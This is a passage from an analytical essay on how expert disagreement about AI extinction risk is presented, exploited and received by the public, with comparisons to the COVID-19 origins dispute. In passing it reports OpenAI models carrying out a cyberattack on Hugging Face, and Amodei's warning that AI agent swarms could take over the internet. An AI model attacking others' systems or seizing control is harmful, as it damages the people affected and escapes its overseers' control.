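This record is a good reason to distrust superforecasters' long timelines, including those in LEAP, which superforecasters and experts gave before the most recent acceleration. It is much weaker evidence about p(doom), because an expert who was badly wrong about AI progress in mathematics can still be right that AI will not kill everyone. The sceptics in the 2023 discussions already expected very powerful AI this century, and the organisers found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux.

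### Who counts as an expert

People who publish AI research know how the systems work, but most have never practised forecasting, as their guess about mathematics suggests. Many work for AI companies or hope to, and would be worse off if development halted for a long time. Superforecasters have proven skill at questions that resolve within a few years, but few have technical knowledge of AI, and nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction.

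Safety researchers have usually spent the most time on the arguments, but their funding depends on other people taking the risk seriously, and anyone who finds the danger negligible is unlikely to choose that career. This selection affects the best-known comparisons. In the 2023 discussions, the worried participants were recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The organisers deliberately chose two groups that disagreed strongly, so the gap between their estimates of 20% and 0.12% does not measure how divided the whole field is.

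Company staff see unreleased systems, and Todd's scoring suggests that their leaders' forecasts deserve more respect than they usually get. They also own shares, and predicting enormously powerful AI can attract investors. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a forecast at all, but argues that it will probably prove wrong. The AI Futures Project has a different stake, because it wants companies to pause or at least substantially slow frontier development, and short timelines make that more urgent. The group may well want a pause because it believes the timelines, but readers should know its policy position as well as its forecasts.

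### Whether the numbers mean anything

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that all such probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a government should justify restrictions with reasons people can examine, and that a probability helps only if it has a sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and old craters. But AI has never caused an extinction, and no accepted theory predicts when it would. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think gains false authority when it is written as a percentage.

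Skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't solve the problem either, because estimates of rare events are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. The chance of that outcome was 37% if her estimates were right, and 99% if the true risk of each disaster was 0.01%. The outcome is therefore only weak evidence against her estimates, even if they were a hundred times too high.

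The 2022 tournament provides some of the strongest evidence for their case. When its organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 30 million. These respondents were not experts, but superforecasters' estimates also differed from one another by several orders of magnitude.

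Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. A government that leaves AI unregulated is acting as though the risk were small, and it should be willing to say how small. Numbers also let people see where they disagree and track how opinions change. The tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers to questions that nobody could score in time. This encouraged them to take care, but it rewarded agreement rather than accuracy.

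In the longer term, the institute hopes to judge people on questions that resolve sooner. Most of the questions from its 2023 discussions resolve by 2030, though the organisers leave open how much a good record on them should count towards a forecast for 2100. Narayanan co-wrote the LEAP paper, which aims to replace bold claims about AI with precise forecasts that events can prove wrong. His objection to forecasters concerns extinction, where nothing can prove them wrong in time.

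The unreliability of the estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. The town's dam repairs cost $5 million and could prevent a $1 billion loss, so they were worth making at any risk above 0.5%. If every estimate is above that threshold, the repairs are worth making even if nobody can tell whether the risk is 2% or 10%. If the estimates range from 0.12% to 20%, as they did in the institute's discussions, the choice depends on whose estimate the town believes, and averaging them won't settle it.

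Some sceptics in those discussions thought their own low estimates were still alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both were far too high. This argument is persuasive for precautions with few drawbacks. But the probability needed to justify a long halt to AI development could easily fall between the two camps' estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in that case.

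## How disagreement about AI risk has been used, and how the public has responded

People have already exploited the dispute about AI risk. In the most prominent cases of 2025 and 2026, critics mostly attacked the motives of the people giving the warnings, which they could have done even if every expert had given the same estimate. Opponents of candour had feared that politicians would use the disagreement to argue that nobody should act until the experts agree, but this has seldom happened.

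Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that well-known AI researchers range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, and that people are already politicising these mixed messages. He adds that people act on what they expect, whether or not they are right, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. This is plausible, but we can only tell exploitation of the disagreement from ordinary argument by looking at what particular people said.

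### Warnings described as a business strategy

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests. He also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

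Sacks was partly right, because safety rules can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If a new law costs every AI developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $10 million spends 20%. Anthropic could therefore gain from a law that it sincerely thought necessary.

But people can believe a warning that they would also profit from. To show fear-mongering, Sacks needed evidence that Anthropic's leaders had privately admitted to one another that they thought the danger was small, similar to the virologists' Slack messages. The quoted parts of his post contain no such evidence. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind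 Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected the accusation. Sacks had interests too, since venture capitalists like him make their money from startups.

The suspicion predates his post. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often dismissed AGI as unrealistic or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies were seriously trying to build it.

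Sacks raised a fair question about Anthropic's interests and then answered it without evidence. His accusation isn't a conspiracy theory, because companies do lobby for rules that suit them, and documents from inside Anthropic could show whether its fears were sincere. He also didn't exploit uncertainty, because his accusation doesn't rely on any expert's doubt.

President Trump went much further in September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI models had carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and two days later Trump responded on social media. He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and wrote that "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He likened the warnings to those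 about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He also compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed him (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

This comes much closer to a conspiracy theory, because Trump attributed the warnings to a plot. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", treating a sign of sincerity as grounds for suspicion. When executives ask for rules that could ruin them, the simplest explanations are that they are worried or that they don't expect the rules to be so harsh.

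Sacks and Trump both attacked Anthropic, but their accounts conflict. Sacks thought the company wanted regulation because it would profit, while Trump thought strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Anyone who accepts both accounts can dismiss a warning whether the company giving it stands to gain or to lose. Trump's own posts also conflict. He called AI risk a hoax, but he also wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

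### Disagreement as a reason not to regulate

In the posts that journalists quoted, Trump did not mention that experts disagree. He came closest on the same Monday, when he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a podcast interview. ABC News reports that Huang put him on speaker and the two agreed there was too much alarmism about AI.

Huang knows the industry well, and there is no reason to think his doubts are insincere, though they are convenient because a slowdown could reduce demand for his company's chips. Taken at face value, his view that the risks are overblown supports lighter regulation but not the claim of a hoax, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated without thinking that anyone made it up. Using Huang's doubts to back that claim would be exploitation. Some people who read the posts and heard the call on the same day may well have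 connected them.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more respectable argument from disagreement. They object that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, which does follow from how widely the estimates vary. Opponents of a long halt in AI development can fairly use this objection. It is weaker against modest precautions such as outside testing, which some sceptics would support even at the low odds they give extinction. A politician who cites the disagreement as a reason to do nothing makes the same mistake as the council member who wanted to cancel the dam's inspections.

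Trump's other main argument was that regulation would help China overtake the United States. People can make this argument about the downside of regulation whether or not they are sure of the risk from AI.

### Alarming claims without their odds

People who want action on AI also leave things out. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, and a headline accurately reported this as one researcher's estimate. But a reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that researchers in general think this, when the medians in large surveys have mostly been lower. An activist who quoted that figure as the view of the field would fail the test for exploitation as clearly as an official who quoted only Huang.

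In the passage of his essay that ABC News quotes, Amodei made a prediction without giving a probability. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more if nobody put guardrails in place. "Could" is compatible with a 2% chance and with a 60% chance. If no swarm takes over the internet by September 2027, his critics will call the warning false, and his defenders will say that he only said "could" or that the guardrails worked. A probability would let people score him alongside other forecasters, though it would not settle that argument.

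### Forecasts that moved

*AI 2027* invited criticism by putting its authors' most likely year in the title when their medians were later. One author has since conceded in an online discussion that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer from the start, or rewritten the scenario around a later date once Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028.

When Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, critics took it as vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus told readers they could rest more easily but that "we have been building our world around a fantasy". He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry because, in Marcus's words, "he was sold a bill of goods".

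Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out, so his objection never depended on the revision. He also had reason to worry about its influence, since Vance had mentioned it publicly. But the delay does not make the forecast a fantasy, because someone whose median is 2028 already thinks the event is about as likely as not to come later. Krishnan's complaint about the title was fair, but no one could infer from the revision that the forecasters had been dishonest. They published it themselves and gave their reasons, which counts somewhat in their favour.

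The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November Lifland and colleagues wrote in a headline that the intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement by AI, looked likely "in 2027 After All". Anyone who took the first revision as evidence that the group had been exaggerating should count the later ones as evidence against that. A critic who holds changes in either direction against the forecasters would reject any forecast they could honestly publish.

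Old revisions can also keep circulating after newer ones replace them. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented a January revision as news on 12 October 2026, although the group had shortened its forecasts in April and August. Voss also wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027, although it was already 2028 when the scenario came out. The article appeared on a minor website, and its errors could as easily have been careless as malicious, but anyone who relied on it would have thought the forecasts were getting longer when they were getting shorter.

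Similarly, Benjamin Todd recalls that many people accused him of falling for the hype of AI company leaders after he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. His own forecasts for 2026 turned out too low. He found that readers would have done pretty well by taking the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months. This is fairly good evidence that the leaders weren't wildly exaggerating what their products would soon do, but it doesn't show whether they exaggerate the danger.

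### Agreement described as collusion

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) describes their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs argue that these statements amounted to a deal among competitors to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

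The plaintiffs do not say that the risk is invented. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if the companies settle safety by private agreement. That claim is more confident than most researchers' estimates of the risk. The plaintiffs also accept that a company is free to slow down on its own, and that companies are free to ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

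So the lawsuit does not exploit uncertainty about AI risk. The plaintiffs may be wrong that a few public statements amount to an agreement, but that is a legal question. Antitrust law exists because deals between rivals often hurt customers. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

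The suit complicates the case for having experts lead with what they agree on. When the heads of rival companies endorse the same warning on the same day, they can look like a cartel. In Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment on environmental policy, near-unanimity among experts similarly reduced support among people who distrusted scientists. Academics who agree in public run less of this risk, because they have no competing products to hold back.

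### A forecast from 2018

Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which later ran the survey of specialists on the origin of COVID-19. In *October Newsletter*, he introduced two papers he published in 2018 about superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans. In the first, he considered whether people might use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool, as the tobacco industry used doubt that smoking causes cancer.

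Baum called scepticism politicised when people voice it publicly for some purpose other than improving understanding of the subject. In 2018 he saw only hints of this, mostly from academics protecting their field's reputation and from technology executives who might want to avoid regulation. But he thought a campaign to spread such scepticism could work even better than the tobacco industry's had. The people who understand AI best are often the people building it, as if agronomists who grew tobacco had been in charge of studying cancer. Many computer scientists were already honestly sceptical, so nobody would need to pay them. The doubt is also very hard to resolve, because testing whether a superintelligence is catastrophic could itself be catastrophic. And some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks where people learn about the world.

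Some of this has happened. Opponents of regulation took up the issue, the head of a company with much to lose backed them, and Trump himself made the comparison with climate change. As Baum predicted, experts have not converged. But he mainly expected AI companies to play down the danger, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading ones were emphasising it and asking for oversight. Baum had considered that companies might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, whereas Sacks accused Anthropic of doing so to bring regulation about.

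Baum's definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely tell why someone is sceptical. To call Huang's doubts politicised, they would need to know whether he would still have them if his company didn't sell chips.

In the second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum recommended preventing false beliefs because they are hard to correct. He cited experiments in which people read a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when explaining the fire. Readers of *AI 2027* may similarly accept that the authors' medians at publication were later than 2027 but still remember that year as the prediction. Baum's first suggestion for prevention was to educate prominent people, though he admitted that they are busy and hard to reach. A president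 who has called the subject a hoax is even harder to educate.

Baum's idea of misinformation was very broad. It included claims that were clearly false, such as Steven Pinker's remark that he knew of no projects to build AGI, when a survey had found 45. It also included claims that experts still dispute and that later prove wrong. By that standard, every honest forecast that turns out wrong is misinformation, and critics could use this to portray a revised timeline as an admission of guilt. Baum did distinguish the two kinds of claim, but a hostile reader could easily ignore the distinction.

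### How people respond to claims about AI risk

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a small test of which arguments raise people's estimates of the risk, using four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave their p(doom) again. One of the eleven was a control, labelled as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

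In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates after reading an argument and 15% lowered them. The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader's comment on the results suggests that this may be because participants listened to the experts. The argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on extinction, while the median participant's p(doom) was 11%, so people who started at 11% and trusted the experts should have lowered their estimates.

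The poll is too rough to settle this. Only about 45 people would have seen each argument, and the organisers did not check the data carefully. The control ranked as the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, so the ratings are hard to take seriously. Participants also gave much lower estimates when they chose from a set of ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number.

The first of the four polls comes closer to testing how people respond to open disagreement, because it listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. This fits Koehler's finding that a few opposing comments can outweigh a full count of expert opinion. But the sample was small, and participants read opposing arguments rather than seeing experts disagree.

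At the Harvard talk in March 2026, estimates of existential risk from AI rose even though the audience heard objections. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might be better at interpreting human values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, reports that 89 of about 180 people answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

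| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and their confidence in them also grew most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. The fall among experts comes from only two people. The two results may differ because Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it, while the AI Impacts participants saw counterarguments with no reply. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey.

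In a third study, researchers surveyed 1,101 Americans online about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and sorted the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed with it. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Neither expert disagreement nor the signers' motives appeared among the recurring reasons. However, people do not always know why they hold a view, and the survey came before Sacks and Trump made motives such a prominent part of the argument.

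Many of those who disagreed objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, so some of them might still support action on AI. Among participants younger than the median age, 43% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older participants. Climate change came up often.

An earlier survey by the same researchers found that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%. In 2023, AI researchers put the chance of a broader outcome at 5%. If these figures are roughly right, even an accurate account of what the typical researcher thinks could make people less worried.

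None of these three studies showed people AI experts disagreeing and then measured how much people trusted those experts. To test this, researchers could randomly assign readers to see either the experts' median estimate alone or every individual estimate, then measure trust after both groups read an attack on the experts' motives. They could then show both groups a revised forecast and measure trust again to see which group was more forgiving of the change.

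### What the polls show

Americans were worried about AI before Trump called the danger a hoax. In September 2025 Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center about its surveys of more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts. The experts were much more optimistic than the public. 56% of the public were highly concerned that AI would destroy jobs, compared with 25% of the experts. 13% of the public would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 51% of the experts. When people named the main risks in their own words, they were more likely to mention losing human abilities or losing control than a catastrophe, although a notable number brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

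Most of the public did not share the view that AI is all hype. 21% thought people were making a bigger deal of AI than it deserved, while 36% thought they were making too little of it and another 36% thought the descriptions of it were about right. These answers are about AI in general, so people who expect it to transform medicine and people who expect it to end the world could both have said that people make too little of it.

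Neither the public nor the experts much trusted companies or the government to regulate AI. This distrust makes people more receptive to accusations like Sacks's, and it is also a problem for Trump, who asked people to rely on the president alone. But someone can doubt that a company will regulate itself well and still believe a probability given by a researcher who works there.

Support for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority depends on whom pollsters ask. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. An earlier survey, by researchers who later studied why people reject the statement, found 59% agreement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed.

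In Pew's surveys, views of AI were unusually similar across party lines, whereas Republicans accounted for nearly all of the fall in trust in scientists during the pandemic. Huamani reports that politicians had begun to divide by September 2026, with several Democratic leaders and candidates wanting sweeping action on AI and Republicans largely following Trump. Pew's interviews took place at least a year earlier, so they cannot show whether Republican voters have followed him too.

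## Where the comparison between the virus and AI holds and where it fails

By the end of 2026, nobody had done to AI researchers quite what Senator Rand Paul did to the virologists. Whether anyone will depends partly on how similar the two disputes are. Some of the similarities are strong and getting stronger, but most AI researchers have so far avoided the virologists' most damaging mistake.

### What the disputes have in common

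Experts in both disputes have a stake in the answer. Virologists could expect tighter rules on their research if the public blamed a laboratory for the pandemic. The stakes in AI are larger and more openly political. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused political groups in the 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to a network that wants a single federal law to override state rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit whose network wants binding rules for the leading developers.

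Jedlička expects the disagreement among experts to last, partly because financial interests encourage people to reason towards the answer that suits them. These interests also make critics more likely to exploit the disagreement, because there is AI money on both sides and people who dislike an estimate can often find someone who profits from it.

In both disputes, outsiders also need evidence that could embarrass the organisations holding it. According to WHO (2025), China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or further details about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that WHO also asked to see other governments' intelligence reports on the origin and had not been given access. Prospect's *Three years on, Covid lab leak theories aren't going away* quotes an objection to relying on information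 from "the very people who have everything to lose".

AI companies likewise have unreleased models and internal records of how those models behave. This similarity also makes people more likely to exploit the uncertainty, because anyone can claim that the missing evidence would prove them right. But missing evidence is easier to obtain for AI, because outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, while nobody can now swab the raccoon dogs that were in the Wuhan market in December 2019.

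Lay people can't check the technical claims in either case. Few readers can judge whether a furin cleavage site looks natural, or whether the length of software tasks AI can complete will keep doubling. Many people use AI, but their experience can mislead them, even though it may make AI seem easier to judge.

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the *AI 2027* team wrote with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world far more gradually. The two groups agreed that AI might soon beat human experts on most existing tests and yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. A botched booking is poor evidence about what the same system could do in a cyberattack, but it may make the user receptive to a politician who calls AI risk a hoax.

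Political camps are also ready to take sides. In late October 2026, Democrats bought $4 million of ads to test voters' anxiety about AI in four close House races (*In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, Curi, 2026). Voters were less divided. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reported in June that both Democrats and Republicans wanted more regulation. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Scripps News, 2026).

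Voters agree more about the danger of AI than about what to give up to reduce it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and President Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. A politician who wants to divide the public can therefore do so by arguing about competition with China, without disputing the danger.

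The midterms may have made the issue more partisan. The network that Anthropic funded backed candidates from both parties, and Gage reports that the Democrats it backed won while most of the Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so AI may have had little to do with these results, but a Republican deciding whether to campaign on AI safety in 2028 will probably notice them anyway. If the parties settle on opposite sides, each will have more reason to quote the experts who support its position.

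### Where they differ

The pandemic had one origin, and if that was a research accident, somebody was responsible for it. Conspiracy theorists could then accuse that person of hiding it. A future AI catastrophe has no culprit or hidden cause yet, so it is harder to build a theory about a cover-up. When Trump alleged a conspiracy over AI, there was no disaster to cover up, so he had to claim that people had invented a danger.

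This protection would disappear after a serious AI accident, and the AI dispute would look much more like the one over the virus. Investigators would have a past event to explain and a company to suspect, and they would want to know what its staff had written to one another beforehand.

Forecasts can also be exploited in ways that claims about the past cannot, because whether they come true depends on what people do next. Jedlička points out that the expectation of transformative AI could defeat itself by provoking people to stop the technology. If governments respond to a 20% estimate with strict controls and no catastrophe follows, observers will struggle to tell whether the warning worked or was a false alarm.

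Two experts can also give different odds while agreeing about the technology. One might put the risk at 2% because she expects governments to impose controls in time, and the other at 20% because he doesn't. Someone who quotes only the numbers could present this as proof that the experts don't understand AI, when they disagree about what governments will do.

By contrast, arguing about the origin of the virus will not change it, and new evidence could still settle the question. Gallo and Jamison (2022), in *Knowing the Origins of COVID-19 Won't Change Much*, note that after HIV was identified, it took about 14 years to trace its move into humans from a particular group of chimpanzees. A discovery in the 2030s could still embarrass virologists who overstate their case.

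The most reassuring difference is that AI experts are open about their views. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*, Paul (2026) accused Anthony Fauci of having been privately "well aware of a mountain of evidence" for a laboratory origin. The charge is exaggerated, but it persuades people because some virologists did say one thing in public and another in private. An AI researcher who has already published her p(doom) can't be exposed for hiding it.

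But openness protects only the people who practise it. AI companies' internal messages are still mostly private, and the lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed in September could make some of them public. An executive who had privately called the danger remote while warning the public about it would be in a worse position than Kristian Andersen, who seems to have believed his paper when he published it.

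AI companies also warn people about a technology that they build and sell. Virology has a weaker version of this problem. Some scientists who warned about pandemics also wanted funding to collect and study dangerous viruses, but they were not selling the viruses to a mass market. The companies' double role makes attacks on their motives, such as those by David Sacks and Trump, more likely. Stating the odds more carefully would not answer such attacks. Giving up revenue for safety might do more to show that a company is sincere.

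Finally, people can check AI forecasts about the near future. In their joint essay, the rival forecasters all expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The second expectation already looks doubtful, since Benjamin Todd reports that AI solved a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The forecasters could still argue about whether mathematics counts as science, or how much help the AI had.

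According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an online discussion, Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his views if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period ends this month, so readers can soon ask him whether any assistant has met his standard.

Over several years, scoring forecasts should make exploitation harder, because a critic who calls a forecaster a fantasist will have to address her record. In the short run, though, critics will also have wrong forecasts to quote. Scoring helps only with questions whose answers become known, so it can't be used for forecasts of extinction.

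### When the disagreement changes the decision

Whether disagreement is a good reason not to act depends on the action. Consider a precaution that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the chance of a $1,000 billion loss. If p is the probability of the loss without the precaution, the expected saving in billions of dollars is

0.1 × p × 1,000 = 100p

This exceeds the $1 billion cost when p is above 1%. The table compares three experts and adds a more expensive precaution that reduces the risk by the same amount.

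| Expert's estimate of the risk | Expected saving | Worth $1 billion? | Worth $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.5 billion | No | No |
| 5% | $5 billion | Yes | No |
| 90% | $90 billion | Yes | Yes |

The experts who put the risk at 5% and 90% disagree enormously about the danger, but both should support the cheaper precaution. The expert at 0.5% should oppose it, and can do so without denying that the danger exists. A politician can legitimately reject the precaution because she finds this third expert more convincing. But if she rejects it because "experts can't agree whether the risk is 5% or 90%", she is exploiting their disagreement, since both estimates justify the precaution.

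For the $20 billion precaution, the break-even probability rises to 20%. The expert who estimates 5% now opposes it, as does the one who estimates 0.5%, just as the town's engineers would split over building a new dam.

Experts can also disagree about how well a precaution works. One may put the risk at 90% because he thinks modest measures are almost useless against a superhuman AI. If he believes the $1 billion precaution removes only a thousandth of the risk, he expects it to save $0.9 billion, so he should oppose it. The least worried experts would oppose it too, because they think the risk is too small to justify the cost.

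The size of the loss assumed in the table is also a judgement. If the expert who gave 0.5% thought the loss would be $10,000 billion, he would expect the precaution to save $5 billion and would support it. Human extinction is much harder to price than a flood, so two people with the same p(doom) can reasonably want different policies.

In the joint essay, two groups that disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a decade both call for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more openness from developers about safety. They also agree that it would be dangerous for AI capabilities to improve rapidly in secret. Citing their disagreement as a reason to reject audits ignores the fact that both groups recommend them.

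The case for precautions against the next pandemic also largely holds whatever the origin of COVID-19. Gallo and Jamison recommend both safer laboratories and closer monitoring of places where people meet wild animals, and think each is prudent however the pandemic began. An article in the security policy publication War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion. The evolutionary virologist Jesse Bloom told NPR that scientists should reduce both kinds of risk while they keep investigating the origin.

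These recommendations make sense because the value of a precaution depends on future risks. Suppose a specialist thinks the chance of a research accident causing a pandemic in the next few decades is 3% if COVID-19 was natural and 6% if it came from a laboratory. A laboratory safety programme with the same cost and benefits as the $1 billion precaution is worthwhile either way, because both figures are above 1%. The same reasoning supports tighter control of live-animal markets if the risk of another natural spillover is above 1%.

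But the origin could affect the decision about a stricter programme. A programme that cost $4 billion for the same reduction in risk would be worthwhile only if the future risk were above 4%. Someone who used Andersen's private estimate of a 30% chance of a laboratory origin would put the future risk at 3.9% (0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 6%) and narrowly reject the programme. Someone who thought the two origins equally likely would put the risk at 4.5% and accept the programme.

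Gallo and Jamison go too far when they doubt that knowing the origin would change anything about how to prepare. In the 2024 survey of 168 specialists reported in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024), 74% said that proof of a research accident would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection in a future pandemic, and 46% said the same about proof of a natural origin. Most of those who suggested specific changes wanted stricter measures in either case, mainly for laboratories if the origin was an accident and for markets and contact with wildlife if it was natural.

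The two kinds of precaution can also conflict. Scientists who look for dangerous viruses in bats may give earlier warning of a spillover, but they also risk catching a virus themselves or having an accident with their samples. Ten of the specialists in the survey warned that excessive safety rules could hold back useful research. For a virus-hunting programme like the one that worried Edward Holmes in 2020, a government has to compare the natural risk with the research risk, so it can't avoid the disagreement by taking some of both precautions. Three years into the pandemic, the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote that anyone thinking about laboratory safety has to work to some degree from ambiguity and probability.

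### The case against making the comparison

Critics of AI risk claims have good reason to dislike this comparison. The origins dispute is notorious for conspiracy theories, so the comparison invites people to see anyone who doubts the danger of AI as a conspiracy theorist. Yann LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor are experts with arguments of their own, and there is no consensus on AI risk like the one on climate change for them to deny. Someone who worries about how the public might exploit expert doubt can easily start treating the doubters as the problem.

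The history of the COVID-19 origins dispute strengthens this objection. Undark's *Is It Likely That Covid-19 Came From a Lab?* (2024) recounts that many scientists called the lab leak a conspiracy theory, although by March 2023 even a small majority of Democrats thought it definitely or probably true. Public belief doesn't make the hypothesis correct, but the scientists' label covered a reasonable suspicion about an accident as well as wild stories about weapons. AI researchers who called their critics conspiracy theorists would repeat one of the virologists' worst mistakes.

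The AI debate was already unfriendly before Trump joined in. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes an online argument that had begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". "Conspiracy theorist" would be a more damaging insult than either, because it gives listeners a reason to ignore what the person says next.

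The comparison concerns how people use experts' doubts, so it does not cast critics of AI risk estimates as exploiters of doubt. Worried people can misuse those doubts as easily as sceptics can. Under the test for exploitation, an activist who presents one researcher's 10% estimate as the view of the whole field is exploiting them, and Narayanan and Kapoor are not.

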